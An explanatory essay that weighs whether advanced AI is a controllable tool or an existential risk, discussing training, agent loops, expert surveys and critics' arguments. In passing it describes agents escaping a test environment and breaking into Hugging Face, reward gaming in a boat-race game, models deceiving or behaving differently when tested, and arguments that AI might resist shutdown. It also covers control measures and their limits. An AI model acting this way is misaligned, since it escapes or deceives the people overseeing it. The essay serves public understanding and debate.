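# Is advanced AI an existential risk, or a tool like computer code?

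## The question, its terms and how an AI system is made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as translating, writing code or planning. Since chatbots became widely used in late 2022, people inside and outside the field have argued over whether AI could one day end humanity or can only do the kinds of damage that other powerful technologies do.

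On the tool view, AI is software that people write, own and are responsible for, and like a spreadsheet, it cannot end humanity. On the existential-risk view, a system much more capable than humans could escape their control and kill or permanently subordinate them. Some people hold the tool view of today's AI and the existential-risk view of the systems that may follow it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of control over its own affairs. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild, whereas a bloodless takeover by machines would be existential if nobody could ever reverse it. People in this debate often switch between the two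 terms, but evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is weaker evidence that it could cause extinction.

Generative AI is AI trained to produce text, images, code or other content. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude are examples. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out many steps towards a goal. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making a system behave as its makers or users intend. Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop or correct it.

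### How training sets a model's parameters

Much of the disagreement stems from how AI systems are made. In a hand-written program, a person writes the rules. A programmer who wants a payroll system to deduct 20 per cent types in 0.2, and if the payslips are wrong, someone can find the line and change it. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a training procedure, which compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the numbers inside the model until the outputs fit better. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what the model does.

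The smallest possible case has one parameter, w. The model takes an input x and predicts w times x. Suppose that the training data hold a single example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6, and that w starts at 1. The model then predicts 2, which is too low. The programmer needs a measure of how wrong that is, and a common choice of loss is

½(wx − 6)²

which here equals ½ × (2 − 6)², or 8. The procedure then works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as w changes. The slope is (wx − 6) × x, so at the start it is −4 × 2 = −8. The minus sign indicates that raising w will lower the loss. Finally the procedure moves w against the slope by a small fraction, the step size, which the programmer has set at 0.1. The new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. Then the whole thing repeats.

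| Update | w before | Prediction | Loss | Slope | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | −8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.88 | −4.8 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.04 | −2.88 | 2.57 |

Each update closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 3, and after ten of them w is about 2.99. Nobody typed in the value 3, but a person did choose the example, the loss and the step size, and those choices matter. With a step size of 0.6, the first update would move w to 5.8, and later ones would move it further and further from 3. In this toy case, anyone can also work out in advance where w will end up by dividing 6 by 2.

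That foresight is lost at scale. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. The less probability it gave to the piece that came next, the larger the loss. The training procedure computes the slope of the loss for every parameter at once and adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on rewards for solving problems. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company got the first results that made it confident of scaling up the training of "reasoning" models in mid-2023. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

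A current model has something like a trillion parameters. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the leading companies mostly keep their counts secret. In an informal forum estimate, Nesov put Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, two flagship models that have since been overtaken, at "probably" several trillion. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A person reading them at one per second would need about 32,000 years and would learn very little, because none of them plays the role that 0.2 plays in the payroll program.

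Developers themselves compare this process to growing something. "AI is grown more than designed," Pachocki wrote in a passage quoted in The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise*. He attributed the result to repeating one simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of computing power. Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also described AI as "more grown than made". According to the account of Pachocki's essay in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026), even the researchers who train these systems cannot yet fully describe how they work.

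The metaphor doesn't by itself show that people will lose control of AI, because people can control a process without understanding its mechanism. Brewers controlled fermentation well enough for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was. But the training process does rule out one simple version of the tool view, on which an AI system can only do what somebody wrote into it. A defender of the tool view must instead argue that people can test, restrict and correct a system whose inner rules they never wrote.

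### From a model to an agent

A model on its own takes in text, gives out text and stops. Turning it into an agent takes a surprisingly short program, which in outline looks like this:

```
history = the goal, plus a list of available tools
repeat:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

Suppose the goal is to find out why a website's contact form has stopped working. The program sends the model a prompt with that goal and the available tools, such as reading files and running commands. The model outputs a request to open the file that handles the form. The program opens it and adds the contents to the next prompt. The model might then output a command that sends a test message. The program runs the command and adds the error message to the following prompt. After a few dozen rounds, the agent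 may have fixed the form or broken something else.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the same loop in three steps. An old-fashioned program prompts the model for a next move, "blindly executes" the answer and updates its record of the situation, then repeats the process. Newport qualifies "blindly" by noting that standard coding agents have long lists of commands that the outer program won't execute, whatever the model suggests. He worries about systems whose operators have given them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, put few limits on what the program will execute, and left them running for days without supervision.

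All four of those are human decisions, which supports the tool view. The loop itself is also ordinary code that anyone can read. But the action in the third line of the outline comes from the trillion parameters, and reading the loop doesn't show what it will be. Calling an agent "only code" describes the loop but leaves out the parameters that produce its actions.

The loop also gives rare errors more chances to occur. If a model picks a harmful action once in a thousand steps, a person who asks it a single question will almost never notice. An agent that takes a thousand steps has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one such action (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), if the steps are independent and nothing catches the mistake. Neither assumption is quite right in practice, because a good check can stop a harmful command, and one bad step can make the next more likely, since its result becomes part of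 the following prompt.

### What specialists disagree about

People who know all of this still divide. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the matter to people who work with machine learning ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. Five of the nine bear most directly on the tool view:

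| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
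| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools also tended to think that people can switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. In the "uncontrollable agent" perspective, respondents who expected self-preservation drives to emerge also tended to be concerned about catastrophe.

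These are clusters of opinions, though, not of people. Field linked two statements when their correlation reached 0.25, which is a fairly low threshold. The average answer on whether future AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Since 77 per cent thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought those risks overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, assuming that the same people answered each question. The table also shows that safety researchers differed only a little from everyone else on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but differed widely over the off switch.

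Field attributes the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the phrase. It means the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the causation may well run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read up on it. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the claim that risks are overstated, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings,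 three of them warnings about technology and one a neutral news article, and found no significant change in views. This result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation, though a few minutes' reading is hardly a fair test of it.

The survey is a thin basis for claims about experts in general, and is better evidence of how the beliefs relate to each other than of how many experts hold them. About one in ten of those contacted replied, and people with strong feelings about AI risk in either direction may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the work. All nine averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, so they were probably calculated from only seven people's answers. The share who think researchers should be concerned differs between the abstract and the body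 of the paper, at 78 per cent in one and 77 in the other. The abstract also gives 21 per cent as the share who had merely "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results this is the share who know it well or fairly well. The statements concern catastrophic risks, so the answers don't show what respondents think about extinction.

A very different method gives a similar picture of where the two sides disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and classified each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared optimists' arguments with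 pessimists' in pairs and looked for root disagreements, which are those that would remain if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

About 40 per cent of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and only 11 per cent values. If each type of premise had caused disagreement in proportion to how often speakers used it, forecasts would have accounted for about 11 per cent rather than 26.

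In one of the pairs, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. LeCun also points out that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Yampolskiy answers that past failures were recoverable, so they offer no guidance about a failure that allows no second attempt.

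Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any group, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them. The language models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. Across all the AI topics in the study, about three quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one such premise, and the models supplied over 40 per cent of the value judgements this way. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which suggests the extraction was reliable. The low figure for values may not hold in other debates, however. Hardly any guests defend human extinction, so a debate about whether AI will kill everyone leaves little room for disagreement about values. There might be much more disagreement about how much risk to accept for cheaper medicine or faster science.

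Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments on each side of the dispute over extinction and concluded that the sides divide on one question, whether AI is designed or emergent. Optimists tend to treat AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate. One of their recurring arguments is that a designed system, unlike an evolved animal, has no drive to do harm. Pessimists treat AI as a process whose abilities and failures people cannot fully foresee. The way AI is trained partly supports each view, because people design the training procedure but not the parameters it produces.

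### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*. Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he described a July incident, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as a "warning shot", and that he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and said in the interview behind Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut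 corners later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The Tribune's *TechTonic* quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also rejected extinction by 2030 but granted that superintelligence will presumably come eventually. Newport thought the companies' unsupervised agents were hazardous but did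 not believe that such agents could become superintelligent on their own. An essay in Prospect objected that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that the press was treating the people who build AI as the natural authorities on whether it will kill everyone.

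## The view that AI is a tool like other software

People who call AI a tool mean several different things, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others. Some mean that AI is a program and that its owner controls it. Others mean that "AI" is only a new name for computing. A more cautious group accepts that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expects people to stay in charge of it. Many also hold that a language model has no mind and so cannot want to kill anyone.

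### A program that people own

Marc Andreessen states this view plainly in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture-capital firm he co-founded. He writes that AI is "a computer program like any other". It takes input, processes it and produces output, and people own and control it. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that evolution spent billions of years preparing animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. In his view, it therefore has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone.

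There are four claims in this, and they don't stand or fall together.

AI runs as code that needs chips and electricity, so an engineer can pause a model, restore an earlier version or delete it, which nobody can do with a virus in the wild. But code is also easy to copy, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact.

Training finds an AI system's parameters, so people do not write its behaviour the way they write a payroll program. Its makers are still responsible for what they release, but being responsible for a system's behaviour does not mean they could have predicted it.

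Andreessen argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. The facts about training neither support that inference nor refute its conclusion. To find out whether a trained model behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, researchers have to observe what it does.

Someone can legally own software without controlling it in practice. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People can also lose control of code they wrote line by line, as happened with the Morris worm in 1988.

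On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a small program that copies itself between computers, onto the early internet. He meant it to spread widely without drawing attention. It got into computers through flaws in two common programs and by guessing passwords. To avoid clogging machines, each arriving copy checked whether another was already running and normally stopped if so. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by faking a "yes", so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) noted that he had underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. A machine reached 70 times would gather about ten extra copies, each of which would send out more. Computers at universities and military sites slowed to a crawl or crashed.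 The usual estimate, little better than a guess, is that the worm infected about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late to help.

The worm had no mind, and its author wrote every rule in it. He wanted it to do no damage, but he lost control of it because he chose one number badly. So the fact that a program is only code doesn't imply that it is safe or that its maker can stop it. But programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within days, and it couldn't change its methods in response. Most software disasters go like this, and a defender of Andreessen can fairly say that he expects AI disasters to go the same way.

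Andreessen also complains that the fear of extinction is unscientific, because the people who hold it name no test that would prove them wrong. This is fair about extinction itself, since nobody would survive to record the result, but less fair about the steps that might lead there. Researchers can test whether models exceed their instructions, hide what they are doing or resist correction, and a long run of reassuring results would count against the fear. His own claim that AI cannot have goals also needs testing, because his remark about toasters does not test it.

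He also questions the motives of safety researchers, saying that some of them earn their living from the panic. But a16z invests in AI companies, so the same argument applies at least as strongly to him. Later in the essay, he predicts that AI will very probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, it matters far more whether owners control their AI than whether they control their toasters.

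### "AI" as another name for computing

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, denies that AI is a distinct thing to be afraid of. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he describes a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. He says that what people call AI is a growing set of applications of that ecosystem, and that it has advanced as all four components improved. He argues that every problem people now blame on AI came up earlier in the history of computing and the internet, so "AI governance" is just digital governance. In his view, controlling AI would require controlling chips, cloud services, data and software everywhere, which no state has the authority to do.

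The Morris worm supports Mueller's view, since it shows that runaway software is much older than machine learning. But knowing that AI is built from the same components as earlier software doesn't tell us what it can do. Early computers used the same relays as telephone exchanges, yet expertise in telephone exchanges in 1940 would have been little help in understanding ransomware. Mueller also finds no clear line between AI and the rest of computing. This is convincing for spam filters and spreadsheets with clever features, but less so for the most capable models, which a small number of companies train in very large data centres.

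His account also weakens the more reassuring parts of the tool view, because if the ecosystem is so dispersed that nobody has the authority to govern it, nobody has the authority to switch it off either.

Mueller makes a separate argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In a white paper introduced by the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), he traces the fear of extinction to three connected fallacies. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distracts from digital governance.

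He thinks the notion of general intelligence in a machine is flawed. People do use the term carelessly, and a machine that passes exams in many subjects may still be useless at the jobs those exams lead to. But the case for danger requires only that a machine be good enough at the particular things that would matter in a conflict with people, such as planning, breaking into computers and persuading, even if its intelligence isn't general in the way a human's is. Those abilities come in degrees, and people can measure them without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

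Mueller next criticizes anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation. He is right about a good deal of popular writing, but the more careful argument relies on instrumental convergence rather than instinct. A machine that has been switched off can't finish its task, so a system that plans well enough might avoid being switched off. This argument could still be wrong, perhaps because real systems don't plan that way or because their designers can train them to accept interruption. But that would be a factual error about machines, which is different from the error Mueller alleges, confusing machines with people.

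Finally, his best objection is to the assumption that superior powers of calculation would give a machine power over the world. Intelligence alone doesn't free a prisoner, and power usually takes money, access, allies and time. Some accounts of AI takeover do go from "much cleverer than us" to "able to do anything" with very little explanation of how one leads to the other. It is still unclear how much access people will choose to give a machine. Andreessen's "control layer for everything" would give it most of what it needs to gain power.

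### AI as a normal technology

The most developed version of the tool view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to become far more advanced than it was when they wrote. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and they argue that people can and should stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

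Their forecast of slow change depends on separating four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an assistant for lawyers. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require firms, professions and laws to change. Methods can improve suddenly without causing sudden effects, because the later stages depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

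Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who installed it saved little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required them to reorganise work, give workers more autonomy, and change hiring and training. They had to learn how to do this by experiment, one industry at a time.

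Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis well in old records because doctors had prescribed the antibiotics to treat it. But the tool is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, when they haven't yet prescribed anything for it. Mistakes like this are hard to spot in a complicated model. Narayanan and Kapoor say such mistakes help explain why most systems that make predictions about individuals, for instance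 in criminal justice and insurance, still use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Commentators disagree about how fast generative AI is spreading, even where there are data. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old. Scott Alexander responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost every task within a few years. Alexander, himself a doctor, argues that the boldest users, not the most careful institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions.

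Narayanan and Kapoor responded to this kind of statistic in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that surveys of doctors often count uses of AI such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors reported using AI for something like a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

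Alexander has a better argument, that only AI companies, governments and armed forces would have to adopt AI for things to go badly wrong. The companies are expert users, face little regulation and already use their latest models in their own work. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research inside a few firms, then whether hospitals adopt it hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. In a footnote, though, they grant that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, where AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn.

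Even if they are right about the pace, slow diffusion doesn't show that people can control AI. The two men largely agree, saying that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other. If AI took forty years to reach every factory, engineers and legislators would have time to learn from smaller failures, which would be very valuable. But we couldn't infer from the slow pace whether the most advanced system in a single data centre does what its operators want.

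### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about safety by rejecting the usual concept of superintelligence, which they find incoherent because no single scale can rank a mouse, a person and a machine. They prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ very little in biology from their remote ancestors but are enormously more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI on its own and people using AI.

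Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI on its own to do much better than people, except in tasks like chess, where speed of calculation is decisive. As tests of this view, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The condition about interests is important. They object to studies that measure whether AI can talk people into a small donation to charity, because people often give willingly.

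Alexander and the AI Futures Project reply by citing a 2017 mock paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, and a very long, thin snake is hard to rank. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. A concept can be vague in the middle of its range and still be clear at the ends. Alexander also sees no reason for performance to level off near the current human best, since people keep breaking their own records.

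Narayanan and Kapoor felt that he had not addressed their argument. Their point was that human ability depends on tools, so better AI often improves human performance too. They had never meant that biology sets a limit. They doubt that heavy computation can forecast much better than skilled people already do with simple tools.

Chess illustrates a difficulty with this argument that neither side emphasises. As Narayanan and Kapoor admit, a person paired with a machine can hardly do better than play the machine's moves. The pair is about as strong as the machine, so AI still hasn't overtaken people who use AI, but the person only approves the machine's moves. Her control depends on whether she could recognise and stop a harmful suggestion, which we can't learn by comparing the pair's strength with the machine's.

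Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal for control depends only partly on this comparison. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. As they describe the worry, greater capability brings greater power, and greater power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that a sufficiently capable system can't be kept from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, hoping the system will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting what any system has the power to do.

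They recommend methods that engineers already use, rather than having a person approve every action. That person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or her firm would lose business to a rival that skipped the check. Suppose that a company has an agent pay its bills. Under the principle of least privilege, the company gives the agent access only to the invoices and one bank account. A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes a limit. A delay on transfers gives staff time to reverse them. A second, simpler program flags unusual payments, and auditors check a sample each month. None of this requires anyone to know what goes on inside the agent. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", although they returned to the subject in 2026.

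Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies will take this trouble largely because of market forces, with regulation filling the gaps. For example, among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge social media as a counterexample, since companies there have arguably neglected safety and faced few consequences because it is so hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable in an essay on technology and society, but it is a large omission if the question is whether AI could end humanity.

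Narayanan and Kapoor also expect cautious adoption to prevent the disaster in a famous thought experiment, in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot whose owner sends it out to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a machine with something important.

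This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes its orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of a machine that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem. They say defenders have real advantages because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Their own sepsis example complicates this argument, since the tool passed its maker's tests without any deception and its failure was discovered only after hospitals were using it.

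Alexander accepts that controls of this kind are valuable while AI is near the human level, but doubts that they would hold against something far more capable. He compares them to good passwords and a spam filter, which protect an email account from ordinary criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Governments that face such a service also worry about their own staff's loyalty, and he thinks developers should worry about alignment for the same reason. The comparison suggests that control has an upper limit, but doesn't show where that limit lies. It also applies only to an AI system that is both that resourceful and opposed to its operators.

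Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, which nobody has yet seen, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that research might show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a chance of about 2 per cent of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The chance of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

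Alexander thinks the distinction is confused, because people also argue fiercely about the odds of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranges from 16 to 40 per cent. He adds that many people dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The distinction seems clear enough, but the asteroid is an odd example to use when playing down a risk, because a 2 per cent chance of impact gave astronomers a reason to keep measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty.

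Other critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad and growing share of human work, and argues that such a world would be highly abnormal. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. It may not be a very useful question, because calling AI normal in the sense that electricity was doesn't settle whether an AI system behaves differently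 when it is being tested, which inspectors never had to ask about a generator.

### Language models without minds

Much of the resistance to talk of extinction rests on a simpler idea, that AI has no mind. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors gave this idea its best-known expression in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. On this view, a chatbot that writes that it is afraid to die is reproducing a pattern from human writing. Andreessen's toaster comparison and Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism apply the idea to extinction, on the grounds that something with no desires can't want us dead.

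This may well be right about what chatbots write about themselves, but the argument for risk doesn't depend on consciousness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays that argument out step by step. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue a slightly different goal. Because of instrumental convergence, it may then resist when people try to correct it, and if it is capable enough, it may succeed. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour, in which a system chooses actions that lead towards some result and tries others when those fail.

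A system can pursue the wrong goal very effectively without having a mind. A chess program has no feelings or wish to win, but it still gets around nearly everything a human opponent does to stop it, and wins. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets scored points. It learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never reached the finishing line.

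So the no-mind argument also depends on the claim that language models don't even behave as if they had goals. This is plausible for a model that answers one question and stops, but much less plausible for an agent that works for hours, checks its results and changes its approach when something fails. Experiments are needed to find out how consistently agents pursue goals and whether any goal persists after the task ends.

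The argument does refute some bad reasons for fear. Hatred, revenge and the urge to dominate evolved in animals, and AI systems don't share that history, so nobody should assume that such drives appear automatically as machines get smarter. However, language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about ambition and revenge. An imitation of ambition is harmless in a chat window, but in an agent with access to a company's servers it could do as much damage as real ambition.

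In a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also called the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely. One of her reasons was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Andreessen is reassured because he thinks the machine cares about nothing, and the two reasons cannot both be true of the same machine. Mitchell's argument also needs a link between understanding values and acting on them, since a con artist can understand his victim's values and still cheat him.

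### Danger from people

If machines have no will of their own, perhaps all the danger lies with the people who make and use them. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They pieced it together from remarks in the press because hardly anyone had set it out in full. Frailty includes ignorance, haste, overconfidence and malice, along with the failings of companies and regulators. According to the argument, AI could threaten humanity's existence only in combination with such failings, so people can reduce the threat by reducing the failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway. On this view, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

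A lot of this is right. The conditions that worried Newport about unsupervised agents were all human decisions, and so was Morris's one-in-seven rule.

The argument goes wrong in its conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. The worm is an example, because the number seven doesn't look reckless until somebody works out how the copies will multiply. They also imagine researchers who each work carefully and separately, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every possible route to disaster counts as frailty, the argument implies only that people should avoid disasters, which doesn't help them decide how to spend money.

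They also think that people may be unable to overcome their limitations well enough or soon enough. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, disagrees so completely with LeCun about the danger that at least one camp of leading experts must be badly wrong. And like Yampolskiy, they think people might get only one attempt at dealing with a dangerous superintelligence. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral source. But its objections to the frailty argument don't depend on believing that a takeover is likely.

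A related argument is that people will have many chances to stop before anything terrible happens. The psychologist Steven Pinker says the way to avoid a malevolent, all-powerful computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without human labour, which they say is a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

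Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will face important choices before anyone builds a superintelligence. But they put little trust in chances to act afterwards, because such a system could probably make money on financial markets, manipulate people and get hold of resources without their help. This reply depends largely on their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Anything that fits this definition would be very hard to outwit, but it doesn't follow that anyone could build it.

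## The view that superintelligence could be an existential threat

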